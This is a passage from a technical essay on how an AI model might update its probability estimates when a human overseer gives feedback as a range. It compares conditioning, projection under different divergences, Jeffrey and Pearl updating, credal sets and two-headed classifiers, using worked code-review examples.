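This condition extends an older one, *coarsening at random*, which statisticians developed for missing data. The older condition covers statements that rule out some states. Conditioning on the content of such a statement is correct only if the statement was equally likely in every state it leaves open. Grünwald and Halpern illustrate this with the three prisoners puzzle. Two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die. Prisoner a, whose chance of dying is 2/3, asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names b. If a only rules out b's survival, a's chance of dying falls to 1/2. But the jailer has to say "b" if c is the survivor, and could say either "b" or "c" if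 a is the survivor. If the jailer would choose between those two answers by tossing a fair coin, a's chance of dying is still 2/3. The answer of 1/2 is right only if the jailer always says "b" when a is the survivor, in which case the answer "c" would have meant that a was certain to die.

Given the range "60 to 80%", projection puts P(flaw) at exactly 0.60, which is correct only if the report is 3.5 times as likely when there is a flaw as when there is none. Suppose the engineer's private estimates are reliable, so that 65% of the patches they privately put at 65% have flaws, and the model knows nothing about the patch that the engineer doesn't. Then the share of flawed patches among those reported as "60 to 80%" is the average of the engineer's private estimates for them, which is above 0.60 unless every estimate is exactly 0.60. So even a model that defers entirely to the engineer should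 normally end up inside the range rather than at its lower end.

### Possible updates must average to the prior

Projection can also be tested without exact likelihoods for each statement. Before the engineer speaks, the model can list the statements the engineer might make and the distribution it would adopt after each. If the model updates by conditioning, the average of those distributions, weighted by the probability of each statement, must equal its prior by the law of total probability.

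An engineer might report "60 to 80%" for suspicious patches and say nothing about the rest. A model that projects raises P(flaw) from 0.30 to 0.60 when it receives the report. Without a report it has no constraint to satisfy, so it stays at 0.30. Its average P(flaw) across all patches is then above 0.30. A model that conditions must average 0.30, so it would lower P(flaw) when the engineer says nothing. With the figures in the table, the engineer makes the report for about 14.6% of patches, and P(flaw) for the others should fall to 0.23.

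The converse also holds. Huttegger (2024) proves in *Superconditioning* that if the prior is a weighted average of the possible new distributions, there is a larger space in which every update is ordinary conditioning, and the weights are the probabilities of the events conditioned on. This extends a 1982 theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell about a single update. With finitely many states, their theorem requires only that no state rise from zero probability to a positive one. Projection on the engineer's range meets this condition, and a Bayesian would reach exactly the same four probabilities by conditioning on an event that always accompanies flawed patches and accompanies two in seven of the others.

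Huttegger thinks the averaging test is necessary for rational learning but not sufficient, because the theorem guarantees only that suitable events exist mathematically. In one example, a person will end up in one of two belief states, and in each they would be 90% confident of being in the other. A prior can be an average of the two, so the shift passes the test, but nobody should want to end up in either state. Showing that some larger space would reproduce projection is therefore a weak defence of it.

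Projection often fails the test outright when feedback is richer than a single range. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised an objection of this kind to maximum-entropy methods in 1971, and Teddy Seidenfeld strengthened it in 1986 for reports of conditional probabilities. For example, the engineer might say, "If there is a flaw, the chance that it is exploitable is 50%," when the model's prior figure is 20%. Minimising projection KL raises the conditional probability to 50%, but it also lowers P(flaw) from 0.30 to 0.255. If the engineer had said 5% instead, P(flaw) would have dropped to 0.281. It drops for every figure except 20%. If a model is told that such a report is coming, it can predict that its P(flaw) will fall or stay the same, so the possible updates cannot average to 0.30 unless the model is certain that the engineer will say 20%. Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem,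 a standard test case for rival divergences, has the same structure.

Grünwald and Halpern find the same failure in a simpler setting, where the overseer gives exact probabilities for two properties that can occur together. Suppose the model is unsure whether a patch has a flaw (0.30) and whether it slows the program down (0.50), and treats the two as independent, so that its probability for both is 0.15. The engineer will make one of two reports:

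| Report | How often | P(flaw) | P(slow) | P(both) after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 1/4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Good news | 3/4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average | | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The probabilities of the separate properties average correctly, but the probability that both hold averages 0.18 instead of 0.15. If the engineer tends to give bad news about both properties together, each report is evidence that the properties are connected, but projection treats them as independent after either report.

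The general theorem concerns two possible reports of this form. A report is *Jeffrey-like* if projecting on one of its two figures already makes the other right. "Flaw 60%, slow 50%" is Jeffrey-like here, since raising P(flaw) leaves P(slow) at 0.50. If either report is not Jeffrey-like, projection cannot agree with conditioning for both. Jeffrey-like reports have zero area among all the pairs of figures an overseer might give, which explains the "almost never" in Grünwald and Halpern's verdict on projection. They suggest that ignoring the extra information may often do better.

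This result does not apply to an exact figure for a single event. Grünwald and Halpern show that when all of the engineer's possible reports concern the same division into "flaw" and "no flaw", Jeffrey conditioning is correct after every report for some joint distributions. The formal case against projection is therefore weakest for this report's main example, which involves one event and one range, and it gets stronger as the feedback becomes more detailed.

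### Virtual evidence and Jeffrey's rule

The example of the two reviewers uses Pearl's virtual evidence. The strength of the evidence, a ratio of 7/3, is inferred from the engineer's range and the starting point of 0.50. An engineer could instead give the ratio directly, by saying that the memory checker's output favours a flaw by between 1.5 and 4 to one. The model would then not have to guess where the engineer started, but the engineer would have to separate what the checker showed from what they already thought about the patch, which people may find hard.

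Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, connect the choice between Pearl's rule and Jeffrey's rule to what one is trying to learn about. Their example is a disease that affects 5% of people, with a test that is positive for 90% of those who have it and negative for 95% of those who do not. Three tests come out positive, positive and negative. Both rules agree with Bayes' rule on a single test, but on these three Pearl's gives a 64% chance of disease and Jeffrey's gives 33%. Pearl's rule multiplies the evidence together, as if all three tests were on one person. Jeffrey's rule calculates the chance of disease after a positive result (49%) and after a negative one (under 1%), then averages them with weights of two to one, as one would for a population in which two thirds of the results are positive. With 2,000 positive and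 1,000 negative results, Pearl's rule gives practically 100%, while Jeffrey's still gives 33%.

Specialists do not find the choice obvious. For *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, Jacobs (2024) sent about a hundred colleagues in AI and statistics a similar question about three test results. Of the seventeen who replied, several updated in Pearl's way and none in Jeffrey's, though some had just used Jeffrey's approach to calculate how likely the results were.

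An engineer who inspects one patch supplies evidence about an individual case, which favours Pearl's rule. But wrongly assuming independence also causes larger errors under this rule. If the engineer and the model had read the same log, multiplying the two ratios would count the log's evidence twice.

### Assuming that the overseer wants to be understood

Engineers choose their words to be understood. A likelihood such as "the engineer says this about 40% of unexploitable flaws" leaves this out and treats the engineer rather like a measuring instrument. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed building the speaker's choice of message into the learner's prior. The learner would work out what is probable given that a person picked this message because it would make the learner assign the intended conclusion the highest possible probability. This definition is circular, so one computes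 it in steps, starting with a listener who takes messages literally, then a speaker who picks the best message for that listener, then a listener who conditions on that speaker's choice, and so on.

Wentworth illustrates the idea with Codenames, a party game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several words on the table. "Blue" might mean "sky" and "sapphire" or "sky" and "water". A player who meant the second pair would probably have said something like "weather", so the first pair is more likely. Similarly, an engineer who says "60 to 80%" could have said "over 90%" but chose not to.

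Applying the proposal to ranges leads to an unexpected defence of projection. Suppose the engineer knows that the model is at 0.30 and that it will move to the nearest bound. If the engineer wanted it to end at 0.70, they would say "at least 70%". By saying "60 to 80%" they show that they want it at 0.60, so a model that conditions on this choice ends up where projection would have put it. Projection gives the right answer here because the engineer chose the range expecting the model to use it. An engineer who doesn't know the model's current estimate cannot choose a range in this way, and a model that assumed they had would misread them.

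Because people reason imperfectly, Wentworth would have the learner use a rough model of how humans choose their messages. The more accurate the model, the more initial error the process can correct. Demski, whose work on learning from fallible feedback motivates much of the interest in ranges, agreed that a learner must treat human messages as attempts to communicate, but objected to building in one theory of communication from the start, because the system might never be able to improve on it. Demski would rather have people teach the system such a theory as part of its wider education.

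### Is the joint distribution available?

Everything so far assumes that the model has a joint distribution over states of the patch and statements by the engineer. Dominiak and colleagues consider this implausible in most real settings, because it requires knowing every kind of statement the engineer might make and how likely each is in each state. Grünwald and Halpern, who favour conditioning, concede that a person may learn what this larger space must contain only after hearing the message. The model cannot avoid the problem by assuming a uniform distribution over the engineer's possible beliefs, because, as Grove and Halpern point out, what counts as uniform depends on the quantities used to describe those beliefs.

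A more theoretical reply comes from Dominiak and colleagues, who prove that almost any way of updating counts as Bayesian if the joint distribution can be chosen freely. Their result assumes a finite set of possible messages that includes, for every event, the message that it has certainly occurred. It also assumes a weak condition called Minimal Responsiveness, which says that on receiving such a message, the agent must not lower the probability of any state in the event and must lower the probability of every state outside it. Small changes in the right direction are enough to satisfy this condition. Some joint distribution then makes all of the agent's updates, including its responses to ranges, applications of Bayes' rule.

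This is consistent with the theorem about flaws and slow patches because the lists of messages differ. In that example the engineer had only two reports to choose from. If the engineer instead gives the bad news about one patch in ten, gives the good news about another one in ten, and announces the exact state of the rest, those announcements can make up the discrepancy, and projection then agrees with conditioning after every message.

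Dominiak and colleagues conclude that Bayes' rule gives no guidance about ranges until someone restricts the joint distribution. That is a fair answer to a critic who only says "just condition". It has less force when the model already has a joint distribution, say from a record of the engineer's past reports, because the model is not then free to pick another one afterwards to justify whatever it did. The same result also means that calling projection Bayesian does little to defend it.

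### Deferring to an expert

One can also grant that conditioning is the ideal and defend projection as a method for limited agents. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, considers someone who opens a weather app and is surprised to see a 30% chance of a hurricane in London on Thursday. To condition on this, they would need a prior probability that the app would show exactly 30%, and one for every other figure, expert and topic. They may never have thought about hurricanes in London. The resulting probability would also depend on their own uninformed guesses about hurricanes and forecasters, and the 30% would have no direct influence on it.

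Roussos therefore takes the expert's report out of the probability space and treats it as an outside constraint on the person's new beliefs. The person first adopts the expert's figure and then adjusts their other beliefs to fit, using Jeffrey conditioning if the report gives the probability of an event. Roussos notes that a report could require the new probability to lie in a range, and that those who favour minimising a divergence can make the adjustment that way. Where no agreed rule exists, the person ends up with a set of distributions. The schema does not settle what to do when experts disagree.

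The argument is persuasive for a novice and a forecaster, but less so for the model and the engineer, because the model has examined the patch too. Deferring to an expert makes sense when the expert's evidence includes one's own. In the example of the two reviewers, deferring would discard half of what they had found. Grove and Halpern make a similar assumption, which they call Trust, that the receiver's probability is always the average of the probabilities the sender might have. A model that trusts the engineer in this sense will always end up within the reported range, but a model should not do this when it has independent evidence of its own.

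Roussos justifies Jeffrey conditioning on the grounds that the expert was silent about everything else. This reasoning works for an ideal expert whose report carries no further information. But in the four-state table, the engineer's silence about exploitability is informative, because the engineer would have said something different about an exploitable flaw.

### What the model would need to know about its overseers

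To condition on "60 to 80%", the model needs a rough estimate of the engineer's starting probability, since 0.70 is much stronger evidence from someone who began at 0.30 than from someone who began at 0.50. It also has to account for how much the engineer's evidence overlaps with its own and whether the engineer had seen its estimate. Finally, it needs some idea of what else the engineer might have said, including when they would have said nothing.

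A good record could replace much of this, because the model would not need a theory of the engineer's reasoning. The model could look up past patches that it had put at about 0.70 and about which the engineer had said "60 to 80%", and count how many turned out to have flaws. If about 85% did, the model and the engineer have been contributing independent evidence. If about 70% did, the engineer's agreement has been adding nothing, and projection gives the right answer. A hundred such patches would give the rate to within about seven percentage points either way, enough to tell 0.845 from 0.70, whereas twenty-five would give it only to within about fourteen.

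Every combination of model estimate and reported range needs its own cases, unless one assumes that the rates vary smoothly between combinations. Estimating probabilities for exploitability would require even more cases. Someone also has to check whether each patch had a flaw, and people tend to check the patches that already worry them, so the record may not represent the others. The record can also go out of date, because engineers may choose their ranges differently once they learn how the model responds to them.

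## The case for keeping the whole range

The case for conditioning assumed that the engineer has an exact private estimate, such as 70%, and reports only a range around it. But the engineer may have no such estimate. Their evidence may rule out 50% and 90% without favouring 65% over 75%. Defenders of *imprecise probability*, a family of theories in which beliefs need not have exact probabilities, think the model should then keep the whole range, as a credal set.

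### Unknown figures and missing ones

In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), the philosopher Isaac Levi distinguishes two things a probability range can mean. A probability is *imprecise* if the person has an exact degree of belief that nobody has managed to measure, and *indeterminate* if there is no exact degree to measure. Averaging over the engineer's range makes sense only if their probability is imprecise, because the range then lists candidates for their one real estimate. Levi thinks indeterminacy is often the right response, even for a being with superhuman powers of calculation, because the evidence can make any exact figure "unwarranted and arbitrary".

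Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* gives an example with urns of 100 marbles. If you know that 50 of the marbles in one urn are black, the probability of drawing a black one is 1/2. You know nothing about the colours in a second urn. Treating "black" and "not black" as equally likely gives 1/2 again, but treating the eleven basic English colour words as equally likely gives 1/11, and nothing in the evidence favours one way of dividing up the colours over the other.

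Projection chooses 0.60 because the model started at 0.30. If 0.30 summarises a long record of similar patches, it is a reason to favour the low end of the range. If it is a by-product of training that nobody could justify, 0.60 has no better support than 0.75, yet it looks just like a 0.60 that rests on a thousand audited patches. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference will show later, because new evidence will hardly move the well-supported figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) accepts this but points out that many people prefer to bet on the well-supported figure now, and that the reply gives no reason for that preference.

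### Updating a set

A model that keeps the whole range still has to decide how much of its prior to keep. The engineer's range alone allows any probability of an exploitable flaw from 0 to 0.80, so a model that adopted the entire constraint set would lose its prior estimate that one flaw in five is exploitable. It could instead apply Jeffrey conditioning to every figure in the range, which would put the probability of an exploitable flaw between 0.12 and 0.16.

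When new evidence arrives, the standard method is to condition each member of the set separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members all apply Bayes' rule to their own opinions. Suppose a memory checker raises an alarm that is four times as likely if the patch has a flaw as if it doesn't. The member at 0.60 moves to 0.857 and the member at 0.80 to 0.941. The other members stay between these two, so the model only has to update the ends of the range.

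With more than two possible outcomes, a list of upper and lower bounds may not be enough. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) describes someone who judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The probability of a win then lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and the probability of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2. If the person learns that the team did not lose, the probability of a win must be at least 1/2, because a win was at least as likely as a draw. Someone who kept only the bounds for each result would have to allow a probability of a win as low as 2/5.

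### Acting on a set

Suppose that holding the patch back for a full review costs $7,000, while releasing it costs $10,000 if it has a flaw and nothing otherwise. The expected cost of release is $6,000 if P(flaw) is 0.60 and $8,000 if it is 0.80, so the better option depends on which probability in the set is used. Levi calls an option *E-admissible* if it is best under at least one member of the set. Both options are E-admissible here, and a further test can decide between them. One such test, security, favours the option with the best worst case across the set, which here is holding the patch back.

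A model that had projected to 0.60 would release the patch, and nothing in its distribution would show that a figure of 0.80 would have reversed the decision. The full set of distributions shows this, and also shows when the range makes no difference. If the review cost $5,000, holding the patch would be the better choice under every distribution in the set, so there would be no point in asking the engineer to be more exact. A model with exact probabilities could also work out when to ask, but only if it could predict what the engineer might say next.

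Levi's approach can also explain choices that no single distribution explains. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice maximises expected winnings only if red is more probable than black, and the second only if black is more probable than red. In Levi's analysis, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, all four bets are E-admissible, and the security criterion favours the two that people prefer. This doesn't prove that the preferences are rational. People may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage, a possibility the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions.

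Critics object that such rules let an agent lose money through indecision. In an example based on one by the philosopher Adam Elga, you know nothing about a coin's bias, and someone offers you two bets in turn. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet has an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so the rules let you refuse either. But accepting both would guarantee you $5, which you give up if you refuse both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others replied that some decision rules for credal sets do forbid refusing both, and Elga conceded the point. Those rules have odd consequences in other cases, however, and other defenders of credal sets think that refusing both is permissible. A model could avoid the loss by choosing a plan for both bets at the start and keeping to it.

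### Evidence that widens the range

Learning something can also make a set less precise. Suppose the model gives another patch a flaw probability of exactly 50%. An anonymous commenter who knows the truth then says whether the patch has a flaw. The commenter is either honest or a saboteur who always lies. The model puts the probability that the commenter is honest at 30 to 70%, whether or not there is a flaw.

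If the comment is "there is a flaw", P(flaw) equals the probability that the commenter is honest. If the comment is "there is no flaw", P(flaw) equals the probability that the commenter is lying. Both probabilities range from 0.30 to 0.70, so either comment moves the model from an exact figure to a wide range. This is called *dilation*, and the example has the same structure as a coin puzzle by the philosopher Roger White.

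Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. Suppose the model can pay 45 cents for a bet that returns $1 if there is a flaw. Before reading the comment, it expects to gain 5 cents. After either comment, the bet could be worth as little as 30 cents, so a model that goes by the worst case would refuse it, and would pay a few cents beforehand to avoid reading the comment.

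Defenders reply that every member of the set updates correctly. The member that puts honesty at 0.70 starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.70 after one comment or 0.30 after the other, which average to 0.50. The member that puts honesty at 0.30 moves the opposite way. The model ends up with the same bounds after either comment, but a different member sits at each bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that one cannot judge a belief by its bounds alone, and that the width of a range is not a reliable measure of how much evidence supports it. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern also argue that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories.

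Dilation cannot happen to P(flaw) when the model has a definite figure for how strongly the evidence favours a flaw, as with the memory checker, because every member then moves in the same direction. It can happen when the meaning of the evidence is uncertain, as may well be the case with an unfamiliar overseer's reports. More data does not always help, since *Divisive conditioning* (1997) finds that dilation persists asymptotically in some statistical models.

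### Learning that stalls

A model that starts with a range of 0 to 100% can still have the same range after updating on evidence. Bayes' rule never changes a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1, and the probabilities in between continue to fill the gap. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

Vallinder shows that narrower ranges can have a similar problem when the model is learning a rate. Suppose an overseer puts the chance of a flaw in a contributor's next patch at 60 to 80%, and the model keeps every distribution over the contributor's flaw rate whose average lies in that range. The model then reviews 1,000 of the contributor's patches and finds flaws in 500. One distribution in the set gives its initial average of 0.70 the weight of ten million earlier patches, so its average moves only to 0.69998. Vallinder proves that, whatever the data, every figure strictly inside the initial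 range is the updated average of some distribution in the set. The range therefore never gets narrower, though it can expand to include 50%. An exact prior of this type would eventually approach the true rate, however slowly.

The philosopher James Joyce accepts inertia under complete ignorance, arguing that someone who knows nothing about a coin also doesn't know how data should change their opinion. Vallinder replies that if a set must include every distribution compatible with the evidence, almost every belief starts out in this condition.

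The obvious remedy is to exclude members that change too little in response to evidence. If each member's initial figure counts as much as ten patches, the range after the 1,000 reviews is 50.1 to 50.3%. If it counts as much as fifty, the range is 50.5 to 51.4%. Vallinder objects that such limits go beyond the evidence, which was the original complaint about exact probabilities. This is a serious objection for a philosopher who rejects exact probabilities for that reason, but it matters less to a developer, who can try several limits and see that they give nearly the same answer after 1,000 patches. Another remedy drops members that gave the observed data too low a probability, but then the order of the evidence can affect the result, and the set may end up empty.

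### A classifier with two heads

The image classifier that Wang and Chau train on their set-valued labels also predicts a set. One shared network processes the image and passes the result to two output layers, or heads, each of which gives a distribution over the classes. If Q is the set of label distributions for an image, the loss is

max ℓ(p₋, q) + min ℓ(p₊, q),

where the maximum and the minimum are both over the distributions q in Q. Here p₋ and p₊ are the predictions of the two heads, and ℓ(p, q) = −Σ q(k) ln p(k) is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Training thus adjusts the pessimistic head to do well against the label distribution that is worst for it, and the optimistic head to do well against the one that is best for it. The classifier's predicted set consists of the two outputs and all mixtures of them. Its uncertainty score is the *total variation distance* between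 the heads, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.

Wang and Chau build the sets from votes. If 35 of 50 annotators call an image a cat, Q contains every distribution that gives "cat" at least 70%, and the other 30% can go to any class, including "cat". If the network could fit this image perfectly, the pessimistic head would give "cat" 70% and spread the rest evenly over the other classes, while the optimistic head would give "cat" 100%. The gap between them would be 0.30, the share that Q allows to go to any class.

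The same loss, applied to the engineer's range, would move the heads to 0.60 and 0.80, whatever the model's earlier estimate. But the gap between the heads does not always equal the width of the range. With a range of 40 to 60%, the pessimistic head would settle at 0.50 and the optimistic head at either 0.40 or 0.60, so the gap would be 0.10 instead of 0.20.

### The guarantee and its price

When the classifier needs a single distribution, Wang and Chau average the two heads. They prove a bound on how much worse this average can be, in expected cross-entropy on new images, than the best predictor that the same network could represent with identical heads. With high probability, the excess is at most the sum of four terms. Three of them account for the complexity of the network, the limited number of training images and imperfect optimisation. The fourth is

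L × (average width of the sets),

where the width of a set is the largest total variation distance between two of its members, and L limits how much a head's loss can differ from one class to another. Collecting more images does not reduce this term unless the sets also get narrower.

The penalty can be large. If the network's raw scores for the classes lie between −5 and 5, L is 10, so an average width of 0.20 adds 2 nats to the bound. Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weak for sets that wide, although the classifier may do much better in practice.

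The theorem also assumes coverage. The set of all possible distributions always meets this condition but has the maximum penalty. Raising the lower bound for "cat" reduces the penalty but makes the set more likely to exclude the truth. Wang and Chau acknowledge that coverage may fail when the bound comes from a limited number of votes. Their guarantee also applies only to the averaged prediction, so it does not show that the predicted set contains the truth.

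### The test on human votes

CIFAR-10H is a collection of about 50 human annotations for each of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. Wang and Chau trained their classifier on it and tested it on 10,000 other images, repeating the experiment with ten random seeds. The rival methods learned from the vote shares as exact label distributions. These are the average results for four of the seven methods:

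| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 87.0% | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 87.0% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Dropout | 85.6% | 0.9% | 96.6% |
| Decali | 84.3% | 1.0% | 94.9% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images, averaged as it sets aside more and more of the images it is least sure about. Dropout averages five runs of one network, each with random parts switched off.

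The two-headed classifier matched the ensemble's accuracy with better calibration and without training five networks. Its uncertainty score was only slightly better than the ensemble's at picking out likely errors. Dropout and Decali had lower calibration error but also lower accuracy. Decali adds a range around an ordinary network's predictions without changing them, so its accuracy and calibration figures are also those of an ordinary network trained on the vote shares. The two-headed classifier was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than that network, but its calibration was 1.9 points worse.

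Each annotator chose a class rather than giving a range, and Wang and Chau turned the vote shares into sets by a fixed rule. The experiment therefore supports training on sets as a way to use disagreement between annotators, but it does not test whether a classifier would learn well from statements such as "60 to 80%", which could be too narrow or too wide in ways that vote shares are not.

### Sets made from actual labellers

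Wang and Chau's rule lets the undecided 30% go to any class, even one that no annotator chose. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) allows only combinations of labellers and environments that could plausibly occur, and mixtures of those combinations. A labeller might be a particular engineer, and an environment the mix of patches that a particular project receives.

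If the mix of patches is fixed, the width of this set equals the largest average disagreement between any two labellers, which developers can estimate from data. If one engineer put every flaw probability at 0.60 and another put every one at 0.80, the width would be 0.20. Training for the worst case also becomes simpler, because developers only need to check each combination of labeller and environment. The result is a single predictor that has to do well for all of these combinations, unlike Wang and Chau's classifier.

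Venkatesh and colleagues also show that disagreement can stay hidden until the inputs change. In their simulation, two labellers agree on most inputs but place the boundary between classes differently. A shift in the inputs has much more effect if it moves them into the region where the labellers disagree. Engineers who agree about routine patches might disagree about cryptographic code, and a set built from the routine patches would then be too narrow.

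### When the system needs one answer

A system that keeps a set still has to act. A code reviewer must release the patch or hold it, and a language model must draw its next token from one distribution. The model can write "60 to 80%", but the probability that its next word is "approve" is still a single number. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about measuring how random an outcome is when the prediction is a set. Any single number loses information, but a system often needs one to rank its predictions or apply a threshold.

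Whether a model releases the patch with the $7,000 review depends on the rule it uses. A model that projects to 0.60 releases the patch, one that goes by the worst case holds it, and one that takes the midpoint, 0.70, is indifferent. Levi's complaint about arbitrary precision also applies to the midpoint, since the engineer gave no more reason for 0.70 than for 0.65.

Keeping the range at least lets the model put off this choice until the decision and the consequences of a mistake are known. The model could use the projection for a decision today and still update the full range when the memory checker reports tomorrow. An ordinary network with one output distribution has no place to keep the range, so its developers would have to add one, such as a second head or a written record that the model can read.

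## When the choice of divergence changes the answer

A model that updates by projection needs a measure of distance. When an overseer gives one probability range for one event, all f-divergences produce the same update. They can produce different updates when the overseer makes other simple statements, such as that one possibility is at least as likely as another, or that something is probable if a condition holds.

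### Comparing two possibilities

Suppose that a program has crashed, and the model gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 to a fault in components A, B and C. An engineer who has seen similar crashes says that A is at least as likely as B. The nearest distribution that fits makes A and B equally likely. But the comparison does not determine what their shared probability should be, and the two directions of KL give different answers:

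| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| After minimising inverse KL | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| After minimising projection KL | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 |

Minimising inverse KL replaces the first two probabilities with their average and leaves C unchanged. Minimising projection KL replaces them with their geometric mean, √(0.20 × 0.40) ≈ 0.283. The three probabilities then add up to only 0.966, so the model has to scale them all up, which raises C even though the engineer said nothing about it.

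The Lagrange conditions show why the choice of f matters here. Write r for the ratio of a state's new probability to its old one. With a single range, both flaw states had to have the same f′(r), and therefore the same r, whatever f was. With the comparison, the multiplier raises the price on A by as much as it lowers the price on B, so

f′(r_A) + f′(r_B) = 2 f′(r_C).

This equation balances unequal values of f′, so the answer depends on the shape of f′. For projection KL, f′(r) is ln r, so r_C is the geometric mean of r_A and r_B. For inverse KL, f′(r) is 1 − 1/r, so r_C is their harmonic mean.

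The gap is small in this example, but it grows as the engineer's comparison conflicts more with the prior. If the prior were 0.01, 0.59 and 0.40, inverse KL would again give 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, while projection KL would give about 0.14, 0.14 and 0.72. With projection KL, a remark about only A and B would raise the probability of C from 0.40 to about 0.72 and make it the main suspect.

*Pseudo-Bayesian updating* (Zhao, 2022) defends the answer that leaves C unchanged. In Zhao's example, Alice believes that a new virus is less contagious than SARS. She sees her neighbour, a respected doctor, taking precautions at least as strict as during SARS, and concludes that the new virus is at least as contagious. She had never considered how likely her neighbour was to do this, so she cannot condition on it. Instead she moves probability from catching SARS to catching the new virus until the two are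 equal. She doesn't change her view of how deadly either virus is.

Zhao derives this rule from four axioms. Under the first three, a comparison Alice already accepts changes nothing, any overlap between the two events is irrelevant, and she changes her probabilities only enough to make the events equally likely. Under the fourth, *Exchangeability*, the order of two comparisons doesn't matter if they neither reinforce nor contradict each other. Zhao proves that only minimising inverse KL satisfies all four.

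Projection KL fails Exchangeability. Suppose the engineer also says that C is at least as likely as A and B together. Inverse KL gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 whichever comparison comes first. Projection KL gives the same result if the comparison of A with B comes first, but 0.243, 0.243 and 0.515 if that comparison comes second.

### Axioms for each direction

Dominiak and colleagues also arrive at inverse KL, which they call "KL", by adding two axioms to those that lead to the f-divergences. The first, *Scale Invariance*, applies when an agent learns that one of two pairs of probabilities for two exclusive events is correct. If the agent would choose the first pair, it must still choose that pair when all four probabilities shrink by the same factor. This axiom narrows the f-divergences to a one-parameter family, the α-divergences. Within that family, only inverse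 KL satisfies the second axiom, *Independence of Irrelevant Events*, which requires that learning "A is at least as likely as B" not change beliefs about anything outside A and B.

In *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) derive projection KL from a different set of axioms. They require an inference to give the same answer whenever a problem is restated in an equivalent form. Their example is estimating how many people are in each room of a building. Information about the first floor should not affect the estimates for other floors, and information about floor totals should lead to the same totals whether or not the description mentions rooms. Requirements of this kind lead to the f-divergences, and two further independence requirements narrow these to the α-divergences and then to projection KL.

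The rule about separate floors closely resembles Independence of Irrelevant Events, which projection KL violates. Projection KL can still satisfy the rule about floors because that rule concerns counts of people, which have no fixed total. If the figures for A, B and C were counts, minimising projection KL would leave C unchanged too. C rises only because probabilities have to add up to 1. Someone who wants the engineer's comparison to leave C unchanged after rescaling therefore has a reason to prefer inverse KL, but Trésor and colleagues' argument doesn't imply that C should stay unchanged.

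Dominiak and colleagues prove that with three or more states, any two f-divergences lead to different updated beliefs for some piece of information, unless one is a rescaled version of the other. In one of their examples, the prior probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and two research institutes publish estimates of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. An agent who must adopt one of them picks the one with the smaller divergence from the prior, which is the first under inverse KL (0.218 against 0.233) and the second under projection KL (0.209 against 0.239). Two traders who started with the same beliefs and read the same reports, but used different divergences, could then each expect to profit by betting against the other.

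### The Judy Benjamin problem

The best-known test case involves a conditional probability. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, borrows the setting of the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin and her Blue Army patrol are lost during war games. Blue territory and Red territory each contain a headquarters area and a second company area, and Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Before the radio fails, the duty officer tells them that they may or may not have strayed into Red territory, but that if they have, the probability is 3/4 that they are in its headquarters area. The problem is to determine what probability Judy should now give to being in Blue territory.

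Most people answer 0.50, because the officer said nothing about which territory Judy was in, and inverse KL gives the same answer. Projection KL raises the probability of Blue to about 0.53. The odds of Red against Blue are multiplied by e^(−d), where d is the projection KL between her new and old distributions over the two Red areas. Here d is 0.131, so the odds fall from 1:1 to about 0.88:1. The more the message changes her distribution over the Red areas, the less she believes that she is in Red territory. If the officer had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, Blue would have risen to 0.58.

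In a footnote, however, van Fraassen reports a defence of this result by Peter Williams. If the officer had given a probability of 1, Judy would have learned that she was not in Red's second company area. Conditioning on that raises the probability of Blue from 1/2 to 2/3. Under projection KL, the probability of Blue approaches 2/3 smoothly as the officer's figure approaches 1, whereas a rule that keeps it at 1/2 for every lower figure has to jump to 2/3 when the figure reaches 1.

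The jump also occurs with messages that fall short of certainty. The messages "if you are in Red territory, the probability is 99.9% that you are in the headquarters area" and "the probability that you are in Red's second company area is 0.1%" both almost rule out the second company area. Under projection KL, the probability of Blue is 0.665 after the first message and 0.666 after the second. Under inverse KL, it is 0.500 after the first and 0.666 after the second.

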